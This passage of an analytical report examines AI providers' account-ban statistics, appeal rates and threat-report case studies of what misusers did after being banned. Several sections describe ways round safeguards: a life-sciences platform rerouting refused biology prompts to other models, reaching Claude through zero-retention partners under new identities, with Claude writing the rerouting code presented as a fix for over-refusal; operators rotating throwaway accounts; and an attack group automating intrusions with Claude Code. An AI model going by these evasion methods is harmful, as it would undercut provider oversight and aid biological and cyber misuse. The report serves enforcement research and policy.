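Some of the rise in bans must come from Anthropic's growth. The company's revenue was $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), which describes its filing for a stock market listing. Subtracting the third quarter leaves $16.3 billion for January to June. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion, so unless it fell in the fourth, revenue grew by a factor of at most 5.9 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the number of accounts grew as fast, growth would explain most of the extra bans. The number of accounts probably grew more slowly, because revenue also rises when existing customers use the models more.

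Another possible explanation is a purge of mass-registered accounts, such as those that reseller networks use to sell access while hiding the real users. The appeal figures are evidence against this being the whole explanation. When Twitter suspended several million fake accounts, the owners of only 0.08% asked for them back. At that rate, banning 10 million fake Claude accounts would produce about 8,000 appeals, but appeals rose by 346,000. Fraudsters might appeal more often against Anthropic, especially if they have paid for a subscription or can fill in the form with software. Still, if throwaway accounts had made up nearly all of the new bans, the number of appeals per ban would probably have fallen sharply, and it hardly changed.

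Changes in detection probably matter too. Anthropic reports suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. The number rose from 613 in early 2025 to 5,005 in late 2025, while bans only doubled. It then tripled to 15,079, while bans rose eightfold. If both series simply followed the number of users, they would move together. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic now counts reports where it used to count pieces of content.)

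The next count may be higher again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that in August and September, after the last period in the table, Anthropic expanded its systems for catching violations.

### Why more bans need not mean less misuse

The number of bans rises when a provider gets better at catching misusers, but also when banned users return. Suppose *N* persistent misusers each replace their account as soon as it is banned, and the provider bans a fraction *h* of these accounts each day. The provider records *h* × *N* bans a day, while the number of active misusers stays at *N*. With 100,000 misusers and an average account life of ten days, that makes 1.8 million bans in half a year without any reduction in misuse. If they had all given up after their first ban, the provider would have recorded only 100,000.

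A falling total can also be good news. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 24.9 million suspended advertiser accounts in 2025, down from 39.2 million the year before. A Google vice president said that verifying advertisers' identities and using AI to judge ads in finer detail had helped cut incorrect suspensions by 80%, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. So part of the fall came from fewer mistakes. Identity checks may also have deterred some fraudsters from signing up, and a count of suspensions would not include them.

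Anthropic also doesn't say how many users it has, so the share it bans can't be calculated. For the European Union, it says only that its monthly users fall "well below" 45 million. Eleven million bans would be a large number for a service with 50 million accounts but not for one with 500 million.

The total of 11.4 million bans is not divided by reason. A ransomware gang and an accountant who signed up from an unsupported country each add one to it, while a scammer with fifty accounts adds fifty. A large increase could therefore consist almost entirely of minor or repeated offences, and a real rise in dangerous misuse could be too small to show, since a thousand more malware authors would not change the rounded total.

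Measuring misuse by revenue avoids the problem of free throwaway accounts. Anthropic told investors in a filing that customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic recorded this revenue before it restricted or closed the accounts, so the customers had already used its models heavily. The filing doesn't identify them, and it combines breaches of the usage policy with breaches of commercial terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money came from harmful use. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also warned that some users could return through replacement accounts and that the related revenue could return with them.

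Anthropic expects the share to shrink as it enforces more strictly. If it published the share every quarter, investors and researchers could roughly measure its success. They would need to allow for the latest quarter always looking cleaner than it was, because Anthropic would have had less time to find the violations in it.

### From successful appeals to wrongful bans

The 10.6% overturn rate covers only people who appealed, and 96.5% of bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. The rate therefore does not measure the share of all bans that were mistakes.

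Let *W* be the number of wrongful bans, *a* the share of those that the owners appeal, and *r* the share of those appeals that reviewers decide correctly. If reviewers never reinstate a guilty user, the number of overturned bans is *W* × *a* × *r*. That number was 42,000 for January to June 2026, so *W* is 42,000 divided by *a* × *r*. Anthropic publishes neither *a* nor *r*, and estimates of *W* depend heavily on the values assumed for them.

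| Wrongly banned owners who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Implied wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 15% |

All of these rows are plausible. Someone who used a free account twice a month may not bother to appeal, and someone who needs a chatbot that afternoon will go to a competitor. But some of the 42,000 may have broken the rules and persuaded the provider to reinstate them, or received a second chance after a small offence, which would make even the first row too high. The base-rate calculation in the previous section shows why some wrongful bans are almost unavoidable when misuse is rare, but we can't tell from the appeal figures how many there are.

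The jump in the overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, as might be expected when it was banning eight times as many accounts. Its reviewers may instead have become more careful or more generous. A large part of the 42,000 could also have come from a single faulty detection rule whose bans were all reversed. Timing may also affect the rate, since Anthropic does not specify whether it counts an appeal when the user files it or when a reviewer decides it.

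It is also unclear what counts as one ban. In April 2026, alpinisme, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, reported in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 employees of an agricultural technology company woke up on a Monday to emails suspending their Claude accounts. Each email invited its recipient to appeal personally through an online form, so the writer at first assumed the ban was individual and checked recent chats for a cause. The employees realized that Anthropic had suspended everyone only when they compared notes on Slack. The company's administrators had received no warning either.

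The company also had a separate API account, and its keys went on working. Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it after the suspension, but the administrators could not look at usage or billing, because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. A day and a half later nobody had replied to the appeal. The employees were left to guess whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had set off a filter. (Fertilizer can serve as an ingredient in explosives, so the guess isn't a silly one.)

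This is one employee's account, written while the dispute was still open. Someone at the company may have broken the rules, which would make the ban harsh on the other 69 but not baseless. Even so, the case shows why it matters whether Anthropic's statistics count accounts or organizations. If they count accounts, this one decision added about 70 bans, and reversing it could add up to 70 successful appeals. A few dozen mistaken bans of large customers would then count as much as thousands of mistaken bans of individuals. If they count organizations, a decision that stopped the work of 70 people appears as a single ban. The difference matters a good deal for a university laboratory or a small research group.

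An outside body could estimate the error rate by examining a sample of bans, but it would need to see what the users wrote. Such content has been hard to get from other online services. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms out of court under EU law. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needed for an independent review in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts.

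### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Anthropic has published much more detail about a small group of the accounts it banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found them. The sample is not random, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the user's techniques. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so the study covers far fewer than one ban in a thousand.

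Anthropic summarized what each account's user had done. Guru and colleagues then matched the actions in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into broad aims, called tactics, and specific techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the most common activity was writing malware, which 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) did. The label is broader than it sounds, because Guru and colleagues' examples include software that manages accounts automatically and code that defeats canvas fingerprinting, a way for websites to recognize a browser by how it draws an image. Both are useful for running many fake accounts. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means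 spreading between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three elements: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Conventional formulas in computer security multiply such elements, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Anthropic chose addition so that a worrying case would still stand out when one element was missing or unknown. One of its examples is an inexperienced user who, with no bad intent, produces a working worm (malware that spreads by itself) while experimenting with a coding tool. Multiplication would score this case as no risk. Adding the elements makes sense for deciding which cases deserve attention, but it means that a high score is not evidence of a successful attack, or even of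 malice.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, and they point to consistent changes in technique. Searching a compromised network for valid accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

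They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Improved classifiers may have found more of the serious cases that earlier ones missed. These classifiers may also have raised the scores directly, because the score draws on their output, so the same behavior could rate higher in the second half of the year than in the first. If investigators also learned to document complex attacks more fully, more of those attacks would have had enough detail to be selected.

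Another reason to be a little suspicious of the size of the jump is that the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques barely changed. For so many accounts to move up a category with so little change in behavior, many must have been close to the boundary, or the scores must have depended heavily on things other than technique. The danger may well be growing, but the 56% figure is weak evidence of how fast.

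The study is more persuasive about which accounts to look for. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score (a correlation of 0.27). The highest-scoring user, a state-sponsored group that ran a spying campaign with Claude Code in 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. That group stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A monitoring system that bans people for the variety of their suspicious requests would therefore miss some of the worst attackers and catch security researchers, whose work also covers a wide range of techniques. Anthropic says it has since adjusted its classifiers and is developing signals for this kind of automated attack.

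For each case in the study, Guru and colleagues describe what the users had done with Claude up to the ban, but not whether they came back or carried on with another model.

### What other providers publish

OpenAI is at least as large as Anthropic in the consumer market but publishes less about bans. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data (620 for data without message content, 146 for data with it and 28 emergency requests) and child-safety reports (126,597). It gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. No AI Lockout, a campaign site for people who have lost accounts, also found no OpenAI table to compare with Anthropic's in its *Public Data* comparison.

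The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires online services to report how they moderate content. Companies used to report in incompatible formats, but the first reports on a common template were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Most services must report once a year, and those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice.

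The template suits social networks, where users post things for others to see, but it fits chatbots badly. Anthropic says so in the overview of its report for May to December 2025. The report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act, so its figures are not the European share of the ban totals above and can't be used to check them.

OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that one piece of content can lead to several actions, each of which OpenAI counts separately. It also states that OpenAI records warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so the suspension totals include people who never lost access.

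In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, that staff typically review the violations that could lead to termination, and that a person reads every appeal. The section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" gives no error rate for bans. It gives a 42% improvement in an internal test of the software that classifies harmful text and images, which doesn't show how often OpenAI bans the wrong person.

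Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists separate DSA reports for 2025 on two versions of its Copilot assistant, its image tool Designer, the programming site GitHub and its cloud service Azure. Microsoft reports on its search engine Bing every six months because of Bing's size. The February 2025 Bing report describes a mild sanction for people who misused Copilot in Bing. Microsoft could limit them, temporarily or permanently, to the access of a signed-out user, with the same functions but shorter conversations (Microsoft, 2025). Comparing a count of these restrictions with a count of Anthropic's bans would be of little use, because the restricted users could still use the product.

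Google leads its transparency site with 8.3 billion blocked ads, 20.7 million removed YouTube videos and 264,000 web addresses removed from search results, but has no headline figure for users of its Gemini models. In its advertising business, Google can measure how often it suspends the wrong people at least well enough to announce an 80% improvement, though it did not announce the rate itself. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* had only the words "Publication coming soon" in place of a link to its 2025 report.

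OpenAI will soon have to disclose more. In April 2026 the European Commission was studying whether ChatGPT counted as a large search engine, because OpenAI had reported user numbers above the threshold (Reuters, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*, 2026). On August 31 the Commission decided that it did. The stricter duties apply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). According to the European Commission, they include giving researchers access to certain data for studying systemic risks in the EU and how well a company's countermeasures work. A study of what happens after account bans might qualify. But because ChatGPT was designated as a search engine, OpenAI may argue that it owes researchers data on search results and not on users who ask for malware.

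### Figures that would make the reports informative

Providers hold most of the missing numbers already, or could estimate them from their logs. They could publish the following without revealing how their detection works:

- The number of active accounts in the period, divided into free, paid and API accounts, so that readers can turn bans into a rate.
- Bans by reason, with fake registration and unsupported countries kept apart from harmful use, and with organizations counted separately from individuals.
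- An estimate of how many distinct people or groups stand behind the banned accounts, and the share the provider sees again within 30 or 90 days. Undetected returns would make this an underestimate, but even a low figure would show how leaky the bans are.
- The median time from an account's first serious violation to its ban, and how much it used the models in between. This is the quantity 1/*h* in the model of the previous section.
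- Appeals decided as well as appeals filed, the median wait, and the reason for each reversal: the provider's mistake, a hijacked account or a second chance.
- The results of an audit in which fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

The audit would do the most to replace guesswork about wrongful bans. A sample of 2,000 cases would measure an error rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 330 hours, which is little work for a company that bans 63,000 accounts a day. The auditors would also have to ask users what they had been doing, to identify safety tests that were mistaken for attacks.

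A provider would have to run an experiment to learn whether sanctions change behavior. For minor violations, it could randomly assign users a warning or a week's suspension, then compare how many in each group offend again. It would be unethical to run such a trial on people building weapons, but most of the 11.4 million were presumably not doing that.

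## Case reports of what misusers did after a ban

Most public evidence about what people did after a ban comes from threat reports, in which investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic describe particular operations they shut down. Ban totals don't include this information. OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and Anthropic since March 2025.

The cases fall into four groups by outcome: operations that ended early, operators who came back, operators who moved to another company's model, and operators whose next step is unknown. A few belong to more than one group. A provider sees a banned user again only if the user returns to its own service and it recognizes them, so the reports can hardly ever prove that a ban worked, although they can prove that one failed.

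### Operations that ended early

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who hid malware in a copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that draws an aiming mark on the screen in video games. The developer used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI still caught the activity through its large-scale detection of cyber abuse, banned all the accounts involved, and worked with the site that hosted the malware to take it down.

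The bans alone probably did almost nothing to hinder the developer, because most of the accounts had already served their purpose. Removing the download did more to protect gamers, and OpenAI could arrange that only because its monitoring had connected the accounts. OpenAI judged that it had stopped the operation at an apparently early stage. Samples of the malware had appeared on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for checking, so it was probably already in use, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely. OpenAI did not report how long the developer had been at work or whether they returned.

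Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, uses "early" in another sense. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake local news sites, which about 320 fake X accounts promoted. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a real audience, but it did not act quickly. The sites were visibly coordinated by September 11, 2025, when they posted nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Since the report covers only disruptions from December onward, they must have kept running for at least 11 more weeks. The ban cut off the agency's access to Claude, but the websites and X accounts were outside Anthropic's control, so it published identifying details for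 other companies to act on.

An operation in Malaysia was probably newer when it was banned. An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build and run a platform for manipulating elections, with about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site's domain dates from May 10, 2026, so it was less than four months old when Anthropic's internal detection led to a ban. Losing Claude presumably hurt this company more, because Claude was building the software as well as writing the articles, though the company still has the code Claude had already written.

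Anthropic put both operations in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Content in Category Two appears in several places but does not catch on with real people, while content in Category One stays in one community on one platform.

The bans may not explain the small audiences, because influence operations often fail without any action by a provider. LKM's network had found hardly any readers after almost 9,000 articles. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that it is still uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all. A ban that comes before an operation finds an audience may have stopped one that would have failed anyway.

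### Operators who came back

In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called Stop News, apparently the work of a marketing company, which ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had banned new accounts writing for the same fake outlets. By January 2025 the operation's TikTok account was already showing an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia, although OpenAI could not tell which company's model had produced the videos.

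The operators had relied heavily on AI-generated images in 2024 but largely stopped using them after OpenAI and Meta reported on the operation, a change the French government agency VIGINUM also noticed. They now used ChatGPT mainly for text, including video scripts and prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Their main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025, though one of their videos had 63,300 views.

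OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have become its partners. Researchers later found that the operators had probably planted their articles on those sites without the owners' knowledge, and OpenAI revised its rating. The operation had been less successful before the ban than OpenAI first believed, so the revised rating is not evidence that the ban shrank it.

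OpenAI also observed that large scam centers very often respond to disruption by starting again with a few changes. One center, probably in Myanmar, had used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. A business large enough to need such planning has a strong reason to replace a closed account quickly. When WhatsApp banned the investment groups of another operation, probably in Cambodia, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had filed false reports.

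Some operators treat bans as routine. One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news favoring the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A program asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. That is three to four batches per account, so banning any one account would have interrupted very little. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detection based on the operation's habits to recognize new accounts.

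### The life-sciences platform

The fullest public account of a ban that failed concerns a case that began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Chikungunya causes severe pain and fever that can last for months. Work that gives an organism new or stronger properties, called gain-of-function research, can help vaccine designers but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic therefore investigated further, even though its classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

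The investigators found that the request came from a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which kept the scientists' text out of Anthropic's records. Its developers saw refusals as a nuisance for their customers, so they had the platform send a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not say how long this had been going on.

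Before the end of May, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told the other affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found.

The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and checked before release that prompts Claude normally rejects no longer went to Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for the rerouting because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

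The chikungunya project also continued. Claude helped edit the project's research outputs, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic infers from these documents that the scientists had done more than apply for funding. Anthropic was still banning accounts connected with the group when it published the case in September.

The operator lost access to Claude for a few days after the ban, and the platform's customers perhaps not at all. Taking down the networks may have made the service more expensive to run, though there is no estimate of that. The classifier had a more lasting effect, since it made Claude so unhelpful for sensitive biology that the operator stopped sending it such requests. This displaced the requests to other models, and how much that matters depends on how good those models are at virology, which Anthropic did not assess.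 The classifier also failed to prevent the later editing help.

The case supports Anthropic's view that providers need to keep some records of use, because the customers who kept their access were those whose text nobody stored. It is also unusually well documented, because the operator still wanted Claude for programming and came back to get it. If the whole platform had moved to a competitor in May, Anthropic would probably have had only the ban to report.

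### Moves to another model

An outsider can rarely confirm that a banned user switched providers, because that takes evidence from two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together provided such evidence in one case. OpenAI banned an influence operation it called A2Z in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude in enough detail for OpenAI to link it to the same actor. OpenAI cites this as a striking example of people switching between models. Public evidence does not show that the ban caused the move, since the operators may have used both services from the start.

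Misusers can carry on without a model after a refusal, as they can after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the plan's main themes were nearly unchanged. Other documents from this user mentioned locally installed Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which no provider can switch off.

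ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but the plan went ahead anyway. It failed for other reasons. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and OpenAI found videos with only a handful of views.

Many operators wouldn't have to search for a new supplier after a ban, because they already use models from several companies. A studio in China that ran more than 20 fake dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies, and a third to make pictures. A pro-Russian writer whose articles appeared in African media used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Such operators can shift a task from one model to another in an afternoon, if the other model is good enough.

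It is less clear whether other models are good enough for misusers. The operator of the life-sciences platform sent biology work elsewhere but returned to Claude for code. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users in China who wrote propaganda against American technology policy with ChatGPT, although they could have used Chinese models without hiding their location. OpenAI did not know why they chose ChatGPT, but the most obvious explanation is that they preferred its results.

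### Cases with no known sequel

For most published cases, providers do not report what the users did after the ban. This is true of all nine cases in OpenAI's reports of February and June 2026. The table lists four of these cases and four from Anthropic. Neither company has published a follow-up on any of these eight.

| Operation | How the provider found it | Earliest dated activity | Reach or harm |
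|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian scripts for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner | Not given | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Articles and captions for Russian state media, from four accounts | Internal detection | Before Moldova's election of September 2025 | At least one item on air, others on Telegram |
| Propaganda plans for three Iranian state institutions | Internal investigation | Not given | Posts on several platforms |
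| Fake dating apps with AI personas | Not given | April 2026 | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Pro-Russian articles in African media under an invented academic's name | Lead from Meta | Not given | 53 articles under that name |
| Posts for Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | Not given | August 2025 | One post with over 150,000 views |
| Comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Not given | October 2025 | Some articles in regional news outlets |
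| Romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | Not given | Not given | Probably hundreds of victims a month |

A ban can come too late to prevent harm. One of the Russian state-media users, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election on September 28, 2025. Anthropic's bans came in December at the earliest, so they could not have protected that election.

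In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its programming tool Claude Code to break into computer networks. In November the company reported that the group had tried to break into about thirty organizations and had succeeded at a few. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The bans presumably interrupted some intrusions, but here too it is unclear what the group did next.

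Anthropic banned the group that pioneered this technique, but the ban did not stop others from adopting it. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that largely automated attacks of this kind had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Free tools such as PentAGI now give anyone much of the same capability.

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian operation ran a supposed research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. It tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and OpenAI put it in Category Five, the highest OpenAI has reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). By their own account, in May 2026 the operators sent schools in Lima a forged official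 email about events honoring Ukraine, and the Peruvian and Polish press carried matching stories.

This far-reaching operation made rather little use of AI in its campaigns. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. Closing the accounts slowed the paperwork, but OpenAI has no power over the center's employees or press contacts.

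The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk dates the earliest to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. OpenAI announced the ban on October 8, so the latest article it had found was at most about a week old by then, and may have appeared after the accounts were closed.

### Four more cases in biology

Anthropic's September report describes four other uses of Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It banned the accounts and withheld names, countries and many technical details. It does not report what the scientists did afterward.

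One researcher at a credible institution outside the United States sent Claude thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between humans. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after the company retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design.

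The researcher moved from one Anthropic product to another. This may have been a better result than an early ban, because the researcher got weaker help and Anthropic could still see the work. But nothing stopped the researcher from spending weeks planning research that could produce a more dangerous virus.

Another scientist had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The classifier allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The scientist was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to infrastructure shared with an account farm it had already banned, so the earlier ban had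 evidently not stopped everyone connected with the farm from operating.

The remaining two scientists worked on toxins. One built an atlas of venom peptides (small proteins) and software to design improved versions. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs, but the atlas also included molecules that paralyze. The other scientist redesigned toxins by computer for a national research program, and asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about the identities of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein.

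Anthropic closed both of their accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported countries. Because the stated reason was unrelated to toxins, a table of bans by reason would group these two with bans of harmless users who signed up from an unsupported country.

### Whether a classifier can read intent

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge can be used to heal or to harm, so a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". In Anthropic's view, the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted access programs, which give vetted users abilities that ordinary accounts lack.

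If a vaccine designer and a weapons designer send the same text, a program that has only the text to go on must treat them alike. The orthopoxvirus application comes close to this, because knowing how a virus evades the immune system helps with both weakening and strengthening it. The dating apps show the same problem outside biology, since their instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the business behind them.

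But Anthropic's investigators did not establish intent either, and do not say that anyone meant harm, although they had account records, institutional connections and in some cases weeks of messages. From these they learned where the users were, whom they worked for and that they had hidden it. The hiding is weak evidence of a sinister purpose, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to conceal their location to use Claude at all, even to work on a vaccine.

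A user's intent may also be the wrong thing to look for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even a perfect test of intent would have cleared them.

Trusted access therefore verifies who people are, which doesn't establish what they intend. It would admit a well-credentialed scientist with bad plans and turn away an honest one without an institution. It is probably still worth having, because vetting raises *c*, the cost of replacing an account, even when the provider can't tell what an applicant intends.

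In these cases, classifiers also succeeded at a simpler task, withholding a narrow range of help from everyone. They blocked the original chikungunya requests and kept the bird flu work off the stronger models without information about anyone's intent. The drawback is that legitimate researchers in those fields get the same refusals.

Software that monitors an account over time could detect misuse somewhat better than a filter that checks a single exchange. A request to keep a toxin's identity vague is a visible warning sign, but an ambiguous one, because scientists also hide unpublished results from competitors.

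Account information also has a base-rate problem. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science, so banning by institution would have affected more harmless projects than worrying ones. A proper test of Anthropic's conclusion would give reviewers a mixed set of projects, some with account information and some without, and compare their judgments with what investigators later learned. No provider appears to have published such a test.

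### How much credit the bans deserve

The effect of a ban depends on how much of the work the model was doing. In October 2025 OpenAI reported on malware developers and phishing groups who wrote in Russian, Korean and Chinese, and found no evidence that ChatGPT had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources. The bans slowed them down at most. A year later, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group with more than 20 targets, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Cutting off a model that runs part of an attack can stop that part immediately, at least until the attackers connect another model. Fast bans are therefore potentially more useful than they were, but attackers also have more reason to keep a substitute model ready.

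The strongest argument for account-level enforcement may be what investigators learn from it. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-written social media posts, which led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators had used ChatGPT only for promotion, but that use exposed the rest of the operation. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that the Russian operation in Latin America revealed itself in a similar way, through reports to its bosses that gave details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

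These discoveries come from monitoring and publication, though, and a ban ends the monitoring. If OpenAI had banned the Chinese user who planned the campaign against Takaichi as soon as ChatGPT refused in mid-October, it would never have seen the progress report two weeks later or any of the user's later documents. Together, the user's reports described more than 100 tactics against dissidents and a team of 300 operators in a single province. Delaying a ban can be justified when the model is refusing the harmful requests anyway, but it is much harder to justify when a scam is taking money from hundreds of people a month.

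Sharing findings extends the effect of a ban beyond one company. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the invented academic in Africa, and OpenAI worked with a code host to remove the gaming malware. Outside tips also show what providers miss. Anthropic first identified the radio operation in the Central African Republic after investigators at All Eyes on Wagner contacted it, although the user was openly producing propaganda with Claude every day. The reports don't show how many similar operations exist that no one has reported to a provider.

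The published cases are a tiny and deliberate selection. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel misuse it found, not typical examples. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or one a month. Anthropic alone was banning about 63,000 accounts a day in early 2026. An amateur who tried to write malware, lost an account and gave up would be a success for enforcement but would probably not be written up. The reports mostly cover spies and professional propagandists, whom a ban is least likely to deter. So although many operators in these reports returned, that is poor evidence that most banned users do.

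The reports may also fail to recognize banned operators who return. In June 2026 OpenAI noticed that an X account posting cartoons from a newly banned user had also shared images from a Chinese operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2025. The same group might have returned, but the overlap was too slight to be sure. A returning operator who is careful enough looks like a new one, so the provider counts one operation as two.

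## Stolen keys, resold access and networks of fake accounts

Revoking a stolen API key does little harm to the thief, because the owner is billed for the thief's usage and loses service when the key is revoked. The theft is also hard to detect, since the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's. A provider that revokes the key at the first odd request may shut down a hospital's scheduling tool over a false alarm, but asking the owner first lets the thief keep using the key until someone replies.

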